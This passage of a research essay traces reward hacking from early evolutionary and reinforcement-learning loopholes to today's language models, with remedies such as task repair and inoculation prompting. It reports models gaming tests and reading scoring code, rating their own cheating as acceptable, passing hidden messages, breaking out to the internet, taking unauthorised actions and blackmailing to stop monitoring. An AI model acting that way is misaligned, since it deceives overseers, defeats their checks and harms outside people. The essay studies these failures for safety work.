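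For these tasks, Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty rewards, each paired with a "true" reward that the learner never received. Some gave the right concerns the wrong weights. Others replaced one quantity with another that seemed similar, or measured the right quantity in too few places. They then trained neural networks of different sizes on these rewards. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many adjustable numbers as the smallest, depending on the task. They also ran some tests with longer training, finer control over actions and better observations.

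Optimising the faulty reward led to a low true reward in five of the nine cases, and larger networks often did worse than smaller ones. In four of these five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

In the clearest example, cars join a motorway. The true reward mainly favoured short journeys, but the faulty one favoured a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. In an invented version, 18 cars are on a 1,500-metre stretch of motorway and two are waiting to join. If the two merge, every car travels at 25 metres a second and takes 60 seconds. If they stay on the ramp, the others travel at 30 metres a second, so the average speed of all 20 cars rises to 27. But over a ten-minute simulation, the average journey time rises from 60 seconds to at least 105, because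 the two waiting cars never arrive.

A researcher who tried this reward on a small network would have seen sensible driving and no reason to fix the reward. Checking it against the true goal might not have helped. In most cases Pan and colleagues studied, the reward used in training and the true reward were strongly correlated across a network's trials, and the larger networks still exploited the difference.

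Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad networks automatically by comparing their choices with those of a smaller, trusted network. Someone guessing between one bad network and one good one would pick out the bad one half the time. Each of the three detectors was right more than 85% of the time on one of five tests but less than 60% of the time on another, so nobody could have relied on any of them without already knowing which test they were facing.

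The results depend partly on which reward one calls true. In the diabetes task, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk, which they were rewarded for, but used more insulin, and the "true" reward was the cost to the patient. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. A patient who could afford the insulin might prefer the larger network. Four of the nine faulty rewards did no such damage at any network size tested, so a stronger optimiser does not always do harm when the measure is imperfect.

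### Closing a loophole after a model has learned to look for it

Evolutionary researchers usually started each new run with a new random population, so nothing of the old exploit survived. A language model keeps what it learned from earlier tasks, so repairing a test doesn't remove any habit it has of exploiting tests.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found evidence of such a habit in recent coding models. Developers often train these models on copies of real software projects from before somebody fixed a particular bug, and reward them for passing hidden tests. If a copy accidentally contains the later fix, a model can look it up. Gui removed the later history and blocked internet access so that the models couldn't find the fix. Nearly every model still looked for it, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui argues that the models had learned this shortcut in training environments that did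 leak answers.

That is an inference from how the models behaved, but it fits an earlier observation. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, which evaluates AI models, describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 often wrote code to read the answers to programming questions, even though METR had not supplied any answers.

Fixing one loophole can also lead a model to find another. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, describes a case at OpenAI. For more than two months, models in training had used an internal software system to pass messages to each other, and they later gained administrator control of it. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It revoked the access, patched the faults and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they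 got onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given.

MIRI has warned about advanced AI for many years, so its review gives most space to bad cases. But in this case, as in Krcah's, the people in charge saw an exploit, repaired it and carried on, and the optimiser found another. The main difference is that Krcah's creatures could affect only their own simulation.

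It is less clear that stronger models exploit loopholes more often. Rogero cites two comparisons that found they generally do, each with one family of models as an exception, and a third that found the opposite. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested on hacking skills tried to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear trend by capability. AISI suggests that training methods have a large effect. This is compatible with the findings of Pan and colleagues, who changed one thing at a time, whereas commercial models differ in training as well as strength. A stronger model could also cheat just as often as a weaker one but do more damage.

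### Can anyone still see the exploit?

Sims could identify his loophole by watching a creature for ten seconds. Someone evaluating a modern agent may have to read thousands of lines of code to decide whether a fast result comes from a clever method or from interfering with the clock.

METR (2026) ran into this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

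| How METR counted attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measure, even though it could see the exploits. When it excluded the cheating attempts, little evidence remained on the longest tasks, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

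In 2025 METR looked for exploits by o3 in two ways. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it inspected runs with unusually high scores, as Feldt had done when his aircraft controllers were too good. On HCAST, a set of software tasks where no score could exceed 1, it had another model read the transcripts and flag suspicious ones for people to review. METR then compared the two methods on runs by an older model. It found five cases of reward hacking in total, but only two of them with both methods.

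METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30%, and on one RE-Bench task o3 did it in every run. METR suggests this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder. Selection could favor Sims's creatures for exploiting their scoring formula, but the creatures could not read the formula and plan an exploit.

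o3 could also describe the problem with what it was doing. After one exploit, METR asked it ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On another task, METR added a request not to cheat, and o3 still exploited the scoring in 80% of 20 runs, the same rate as without the request. When METR told it that researchers would use the code in work on Alzheimer's disease, and asked it to take no shortcuts, it did so in 14 of 20. With so few runs, small differences between the prompts may be chance, but none of them came close to solving the problem. If a designer's error means failing to tell the optimiser what one wants, it is hard to find that error here.

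Asking models afterwards is generally not a reliable check. AISI found that models described their attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time, and that their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes results, which works only as long as the reviewers can recognise cheating when they read it.

METR warned in 2025 that training a monitor to spot cheating and then penalising whatever it catches could teach models to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Ofria's first test had this fault, because it deleted only the organisms that looked fast, and the population filled with fast organisms that looked slow. METR thought it would be sounder, though harder, to use the monitor to find exploits and then repair the scoring, as practitioners had done before 2015.

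METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, since more serious problems would probably have been visible too. METR said it could become more worried if later models appeared to behave much better, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Fewer visible exploits would have been good news for Krcah, but they are an ambiguous sign in a model that may be able to tell when it is being tested.

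### What another run costs

If a model has learned to exploit its rewards, a fresh start means retraining it from a point before it learned to do so. Whether that is necessary depends on how much exploiting rewards affects the model's other behaviour.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported experiments in which models that had learned to exploit faulty coding tasks went on to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Rogero notes that training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A developer who checked only conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

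Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced the main result with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to pass the tests without solving the problems. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so in nearly every attempt. They then gave the models unrelated opportunities to misbehave. In one, a model could blackmail someone to stop the company from installing a monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague for a regulatory offence to expand its own role. Models that had learned to cheat misbehaved clearly more than those that had not.

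They compared three ways of preventing this:

- **Repairing the tasks.** Models trained on a version without the loopholes did not learn to cheat, and misbehaved less.
- **Changing the instructions.** During training, a prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but its other behaviour was about as good as that of models that had never learned to. Researchers call this inoculation prompting.
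- **Changing the model's beliefs beforehand.** They first trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then spoke more favourably of reward hacking, but after it learned to cheat it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents.

The documents' failure matters to anyone checking whether a repair has worked. Jose and Stastny questioned the model directly, argued with it and asked it to judge its own work, and in all these tests it appeared to have adopted the new belief. It took further training to reveal that the method had failed.

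Inoculation prompting had also been the most reliable remedy in Anthropic's experiments, but in another attempt to replicate them, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it. Anthropic has acknowledged that effective prompts can be hard to choose in advance and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. Even where inoculation prompting works, it leaves the loophole open and changes only what the model learns from using it. Repairing the tasks before training is still the most straightforward remedy, if someone finds the loopholes in time.

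A rerun cannot undo what an agent has already done outside the computer. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test in July 2026 in which agents had access to the open internet and some of their safety filters were off. The agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's security staff noticed only when they detected unusual data leaving its systems. In 1960, Wiener had worried that people might understand what a machine was doing too late to interfere. Sims could ignore that worry because every trial ended after ten seconds and affected nobody.

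### Where repairing the measure still works

Fixing the measure and running again works best today in systems that resemble the old experiments, such as AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-rewriting system. A mathematician using it can throw away a bad result, correct the checker and search again without harming anyone. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve exploited "leaky" checkers, including some that tested only a sample of points when a condition was supposed to hold everywhere.

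Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the checker tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

passes, because it is exactly zero at all 11 points, though it is negative everywhere between them. Testing twice as many points would catch this function, but replacing the 10 with 20 would defeat the new checker. The researcher could go on adding points forever. A proof that covers the whole interval closes all these loopholes together, as shuffling did for the food and poison. Mathematics often allows such a check, which is a good reason to expect its loopholes to run out. Most of what people want from a robot or an assistant has no equivalent.

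Being able to rerun an experiment easily does not guarantee that anyone will notice the first exploit. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced an evolutionary system that wrote programs for graphics chips, and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outsiders could not reproduce them. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" which sometimes let it avoid the check for correct answers. As with Krcah's results, the numbers alone had looked very good, but this time they were published before the exploit was discovered.

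Sakana then repaired the measure, and seven months later it presented a stricter set of tests in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). The maintainers of KernelBench, a widely used benchmark for such programs, also revised their tests. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists the exploits they had seen, including programs that did no work and relied on the evaluation code to read its result from reused memory. Once a few people had published the tricks, everyone working on the problem could check for them, which had rarely been possible when such stories were not shared outside the laboratory.

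Some researchers now automate the cycle. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, examined 1,968 tasks from five sets of tests for AI agents and found that leading models could exploit 323 of them, or 16%, when given only the task description. They describe the usual response as manual and reactive, and propose a loop that alternates between attacking a task's scoring and repairing it. Another round then takes much less work, and the loop finds exploits before anyone uses the task for training. But it can close only the loopholes that its attacker finds. If the attacker is weaker than the models that later take the test, its failure to find more loopholes doesn't show that none remain, just as the sensible driving of Pan and colleagues' smallest networks didn't show that their reward was sound.

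## Why loopholes were not treated as a safety problem before 2015

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated cyclist rode in loops to collect its reward for progress, and other researchers learned from this to be careful with shaping rewards. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, with the game's score as the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine learning, describes how the boat circled in a lagoon and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and did not finish the race, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

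The cyclist and the boat had almost the same loophole. Both agents could collect a reward repeatedly without reaching the goal, and neither did any harm. But the cyclist had been treated as a lesson in how to speed up learning, while the boat became a standard example in AI safety.

There are at least six possible explanations for the earlier lack of concern. Several could be true at once, but they predict different things:

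| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The stakes were low | Researchers worried more when a loophole appeared in a physical or deployed system |
| Optimisers were weak | Researchers mostly complained that nothing worked, and worried about loopholes as methods improved |
| The theory took the reward as given | Fields with such a theory paid less attention to loopholes than fields without one |
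| Researchers valued surprise | People looking for novelty worried less than engineers did |
| Little was in print | Concern grew after the stories were published |
| Each field had its own words | Concern grew after somebody connected the fields |

### Loopholes that cost a rerun

Most loopholes before 2015 occurred only in simulators, including Sims's falling towers, which wasted a few hours of his time. When researchers used real hardware, such as Layzell's board of transistors, it was usually too small to be dangerous.

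Online advertising was an exception. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a program that shows popular advertisements in larger type. Suppose two ads are equally good, and 1% of viewers click on either one in normal type. After 1,000 views each, one happens to have 13 clicks and the other 8. The program enlarges the first, and 2% of viewers now click on it. Over the next 1,000 views each, the first ad gets about 20 clicks and the other about 10, which seems to confirm that the first was better. The program was supposed to learn from clicks which ads were useful, but its choice of type size now affects the clicks.

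Researchers studied problems like reward loopholes closely when money depended on them, but treated them as a matter of statistics and system design. In 2013, for example, Léon Bottou and colleagues published a long analysis of learning systems for advertising. Amodei and colleagues write that a company could catch an obviously broken feedback loop in testing, or replace the system after bad results and lose some revenue in the meantime.

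GenProg's candidate programs also had an effect outside the laboratory when they sent so many emails that Amazon warned the developers about spam. Weimer told this as a funny story. Even the cases with outside effects did little damage, so low stakes explain fairly well why practitioners were calm about loopholes.

People worried about the boat because of what they expected later systems to do. The boat itself was as harmless as the cyclist, so low stakes do not explain the reaction to it. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a study of expert opinion, reports that AI safety and AI ethics became formal fields from the mid-2010s, as organisations were adopting AI in practice. This timing fits the low-stakes explanation, but it also fits others, because learning algorithms were improving quickly in the same years.

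### Learners that rarely learned

In the 1990s, people who trained agents by reward were still struggling to make their methods work on large problems, a more basic difficulty than loopholes. In *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) wrote of "formidable computational obstacles" and concluded that many techniques worked on small problems but very few worked on large ones. The survey's main sections cover exploration, delayed rewards, learning a model of the environment, generalising between similar states, and coping with hidden information, but none is about choosing a reward that captures what the designer wants.

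The theory generally assumed that a program could list every state and store it in memory. A robot with eight sensors, each with ten possible readings, has 100 million states. A table with a four-byte estimate for each of four actions in every state would take up 1.6 gigabytes, when a good desktop computer had perhaps 32 megabytes of memory. Someone with this problem would worry first about whether the robot could learn anything.

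Amodei and colleagues suggest that reward hacking may have received so little study because agents were weak, and an agent may have to be quite sophisticated to exploit its reward in a dangerous way. Weak optimisers still found plenty of loopholes, and Lehman and colleagues point out that exploiting a measure is often simpler than doing the task. The optimisers' weakness helps explain why these loopholes did no harm, but researchers still had many of them to study.

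### A reward that comes from outside

The standard theory of reinforcement learning leaves the choice of reward to the designer, so theorists could prove a great deal about learning without asking whether the reward was the right one. They did know that a small change in the objective could change the best behaviour. Kaelbling and colleagues' survey gives the example of an agent choosing between three routes. The first soon yields a reward of 2 per step, the second takes longer to reach but yields 10, and the third takes slightly longer again and yields 11. The first route is best if the agent plans only five steps ahead. The second is best if the agent uses a discount factor of 0.9, which makes that route worth 59.0 against 58.5 for the third. The third is best if the agent maximises its long-run average reward. The survey therefore advises choosing carefully how to add up rewards, but it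 treats the rewards themselves as given.

This explanation has two weaknesses. First, some reinforcement learning theorists did study rewards, as in the 1999 proof about reward shaping and the later work on learning rewards from experts. Second, evolutionary computation had no theory that placed the fitness function outside the designer's control. Its practitioners knew that a person had written the function, and they had more loophole stories than anyone else, but they did not start a safety field either.

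The formal theory may even have helped people see a general problem. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risk from AI, writers on the subject began using decision theory in the 2000s and modelling AI systems as agents that maximise expected value. Mainstream AI research was moving towards the same model. With this model, these writers could identify many potential problems without a powerful system to examine.

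In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues used the standard theory to give the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a substitute reward "unhackable" if increasing its expected total can never decrease the expected total of the true reward. When an agent can choose any policy, hardly any useful substitute meets this condition. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each race finished, and the substitute is the same plus 0.01 for each target hit. If the agent can give up one race to hit 101 more targets, the substitute reward rises by 0.01 while the true reward falls by 1. Almost any difference between two rewards creates such a trade. The argument relies on expected reward being a weighted sum of how often the agent does each thing. Theorists had known this for decades, so they could probably have proved the result in the 1990s if somebody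 had asked the question.

### Welcome surprises

Some researchers had good reason to be pleased when a search found something unexpected. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues published a method that helps a six-legged robot keep walking after damage. Their program looked for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk without its feet touching the ground, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This gait met the literal request, and a robot with broken feet might well need it.

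Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved small robots that had to find food and avoid poison, and could signal with a blue light. In some runs, robots came to treat blue as a sign of food, and competing robots then evolved to light up near the poison. Lehman and colleagues compare this to dishonest signals and mimicry in nature. To a biologist, this behavior was a finding about communication, so it didn't need to be fixed.

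Enjoyment of loopholes helps explain why people in artificial life were not alarmed. But many engineers found loopholes irritating, and they simply repaired their measures and carried on, which suggests that enjoyment was not the main obstacle to concern. Enjoyment does not prevent concern either, since Dharna and colleagues celebrate the inventiveness of learning systems and warn about it in the same abstract.

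### What was already in print

Publishing habits kept most of the stories out of journals, so few people could see how many there were. This was probably not the main obstacle, because *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treated reward hacking as a safety problem in 2016, two years before Lehman and colleagues released their collection of stories. Dharna and colleagues write that such stories still circulate mainly as "informal cautionary tales or amusing anecdotes". By then, reward hacking had become an established research topic without a complete written record.

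Publication affected which cases people remembered. When Amodei and colleagues wanted an example from evolutionary computation, they described Layzell's radio, one of the few loopholes with its own paper. But that paper had been out for 14 years by then, and publishing it had not been enough to start a field of research on loopholes.

### Older names for the problem

Social scientists had described much the same problem in the 1970s. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt the number and distort whatever it measures, which is now called Campbell's law. For example, if a school's funding depends on test scores, its teachers may drill pupils for the test and neglect everything else. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once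 people use it for control. People usually shorten this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Both laws were about people, who have their own reasons to manipulate a number, so a computer scientist might have thought they did not apply to random mutation. But part of the problem is statistical and occurs even without motives. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 10 candidates scores about 2.2 on average, of which 1.1 is error. The best of 10,000 scores about 5.4, of which 2.7 is error. A larger search finds a better candidate on average, but the winning score also overstates that candidate's quality by more.

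Quality falls when the search reaches candidates for which the measure no longer tracks quality. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that normally cleans more when it uses more bleach. If the designer rewards it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. A weak learner that only tried different ways of cleaning might never discover this, and the designer would have good evidence that bleach use was a fair measure of cleaning.

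Protein engineers had a closer parallel in directed evolution, where they make many variants of a gene, test the resulting proteins, keep the best and repeat. According to Lehman and colleagues, testing for exactly the right property is often slow, so experimenters use a quicker test. For example, a team that wants an enzyme to break down plant fibre might test it on a small molecule that releases dye when split. After several rounds, the enzyme may be excellent at splitting the dye molecule but no better at breaking down fibre. This risk is the reason for the field's first rule, "you get what you select for".

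Protein engineers had almost exactly the same problem with their enzyme tests as practitioners had with fitness functions, since neither the enzymes nor the tests had motives. They had a short, memorable name for the problem and treated it as advice on designing experiments. A common vocabulary might have helped other fields notice the resemblance, but this case suggests that a name alone would not have made them see a safety problem.

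Reinforcement learning and evolutionary computation were separate fields. Kaelbling and colleagues name two main strategies for reinforcement learning problems. They say that work on genetic algorithms has taken the first, and they devote their survey almost entirely to the second. By contrast, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* opens by grouping the racing boat, Layzell's radio, and universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective.

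Like Wiener and Russell, a few others had made part of this connection before 2015. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked computer scientists to find a formal version of Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must not harm people, though they were concerned mainly with planning programs. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed agents with access to a "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its own perceptions so that it appears to be earning a high reward. In 2014 Daniel Dewey argued that designing good rewards would become harder and more important as reinforcement learners became more general and autonomous. His argument closely resembles the one that became famous two years later, but it was mostly theoretical, and practitioners had no obvious reason to read it.

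### The 2016 paper

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, some of them well known for their work on machine learning. It defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from a badly designed system, and lists five research problems. Two of these, reward hacking and negative side effects, arise because the designer has written the wrong objective. An example of a negative side effect is a robot knocking over a vase because its objective gives it no reason to avoid doing so.

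Much of the material on reward loopholes in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) was old. Its cleaning robot that makes messes so that it can clean them up resembles the vacuum cleaner in Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, and its acknowledgments list Norvig among those who gave feedback. The paper also uses Goodhart's law, the evolved radio, feedback loops in advertising and agents that win video games through glitches.

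Their main change was to reject the idea that bad objectives are only "failures in competence by individual designers". They argue that designers in many fields make similar mistakes because the mistakes have general causes, and suggest six:

- An agent often sees its goal only through imperfect sensors, so a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes.
- A complicated system has more bugs, and a capable agent has more ways to reach them.
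- An abstract concept may have to be learned by a neural network, which can be badly wrong about unusual inputs.
- A measure may stop tracking the goal once an agent optimises it strongly, which is Goodhart's law.
- Part of the objective may reinforce itself, as with the enlarged advertisements.
- Something physical has to compute the reward, and the agent may be able to change it, much as GenProg deleted the files of correct answers.

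"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposed remedies for whole classes of loophole. For example, a designer could deliberately leave a few weaknesses in a system as trip wires and stop the agent if it exploits one. The paper acknowledged that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wires and avoid them.

The examples came from so many different fields that they are good evidence that no single method or laboratory was to blame. They provide little evidence of how often loopholes occur, and none was a disaster. Amodei and colleagues accepted that these problems might not arise in the simple systems of 2016, or that developers could correct them "without too much harm". Their case for treating loopholes as a safety problem depended on a forecast that agents would become more autonomous, act in more complicated environments and control things such as industrial processes.

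In 2020, Lehman and colleagues made the connection to AI safety from the evolutionary computation side. In their discussion section, they link their stories about fitness functions to AI safety and mention reward hacking by name. They suggest that people could use digital evolution to develop intuitions about incentives, and advise practitioners to look for ways an agent could exploit harmless-looking design choices. This is only a small part of the paper. Lehman and Clune also co-wrote the 2026 sequel, *AI Finds A Way*, whose abstract says that its stories are "particularly important for the safety of future AI systems".

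### Who took the problem up

Studies of how AI safety began suggest a seventh explanation, that hardly anyone before about 2015 had the job of studying loopholes in general. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to philosophical writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were concerned about human extinction. In its account, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned their concerns into a technical research agenda. The people with a general theory of loopholes were therefore mostly different from the practitioners who had examples of them.

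*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* argues that AI safety grew out of overlapping communities interested in existential risk, the long-term future and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. These communities ran online forums, gave career advice and attracted large amounts of funding. Shazeda Ahmed, one of the paper's researchers, told a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) that the community had developed its "own terminology, source texts, and knowledge claims". Evolutionary roboticists had nothing like this for their loopholes, whereas a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, helped support Paul Christiano, one of the six people who wrote the 2016 paper.

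*Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by an AI professor, describes a similar attitude within machine learning. After joining the University of Montreal's deep learning group in 2013, the professor found that most other researchers hadn't really thought about whether to fear advanced AI. The professor had also considered that they might have good reasons not to fear it, or might look forward to AI replacing humanity. According to the memoir, the argument really began with Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which annoyed AI researchers so much that they felt they had to respond in public.

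The memoir also suggests that the 2016 paper did not win over the field by itself. Professors still told students who wanted to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, that it was a waste of time. Interest surged from 2020, when alignment methods proved useful for making language models do what their developers wanted. This is one person's recollection, and the author had argued about AI risk for years, but it fits the earlier history, in which practitioners had always worked on loopholes that kept them from getting a useful result.

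*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes reward hacking as a practical safety problem that people have recognised for a decade, and cites the 2016 paper. That year is a reasonable date for the new classification, but everyday practice changed much less and still resembled Sims's routine of patching loopholes as they appeared. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) criticises safety researchers themselves for mostly treating loopholes as engineering problems, finding one, patching it and waiting for the next.

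### What practitioners could have known

Practitioners can only be judged fairly by what they knew at the time. In 2005, for example, a researcher knew that loopholes had wasted some computing time and embarrassed people, that somebody usually noticed them, and that a few repairs usually worked. Powerful AI also seemed remote. *Diary of a Doomer* recalls a 2009 lecture on neural networks that ended with the conventional wisdom that "they don't work". Spending years on the dangers of strong optimisers would have seemed an odd choice to someone whose robot struggled with basic navigation.

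Practitioners also worked on whole classes of loophole, not only the individual cases in the stories. Ng, Harada and Russell proved which shaping rewards could be added without changing the optimal policy, Jakobi designed simulators whose faults a controller could not rely on, and Jin and colleagues developed ways to keep a search from exploiting errors in an approximate model. None of them called this safety research, and they did not need to, because the immediate benefit was a better robot or turbine blade.

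Still, practitioners' own evidence suggested that designers' mistakes only partly explained loopholes. Lehman and colleagues report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions, but that even they sometimes get comical results when they start work with a new simulation.

Some searches had also defeated checks and restrictions that researchers had added deliberately. Ofria's organisms stopped replicating when his system tested them. Around 2015, Ecarlat and colleagues disabled a robot arm's gripper so that the arm could only push a box. The search found that hitting the box in a certain way forced the gripper open and left it holding the box firmly. Clune and colleagues reported in 2008 that when they let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, evolution turned mutations off, which helped in the short term but prevented further adaptation. Researchers had a practical reason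 to ask how to build a check that a search could not get around, even if they did not believe in superintelligence, because an answer would have saved them time.

They could also have tested whether stronger searches found more loopholes, as Pan and colleagues did with reinforcement learners in 2022. Sims's runs of 300 creatures took about three hours, so a run with 30 would have taken about 20 minutes, and one with 3,000 about 30 hours. They could have repeated each run several times with the original velocity score and counted how many ended in falling towers. Larger populations that learned to walk would have supported the view that loopholes were a temporary nuisance, while ones that only produced taller towers would have given researchers a reason to worry about stronger optimisers two decades before they had to work with such systems.
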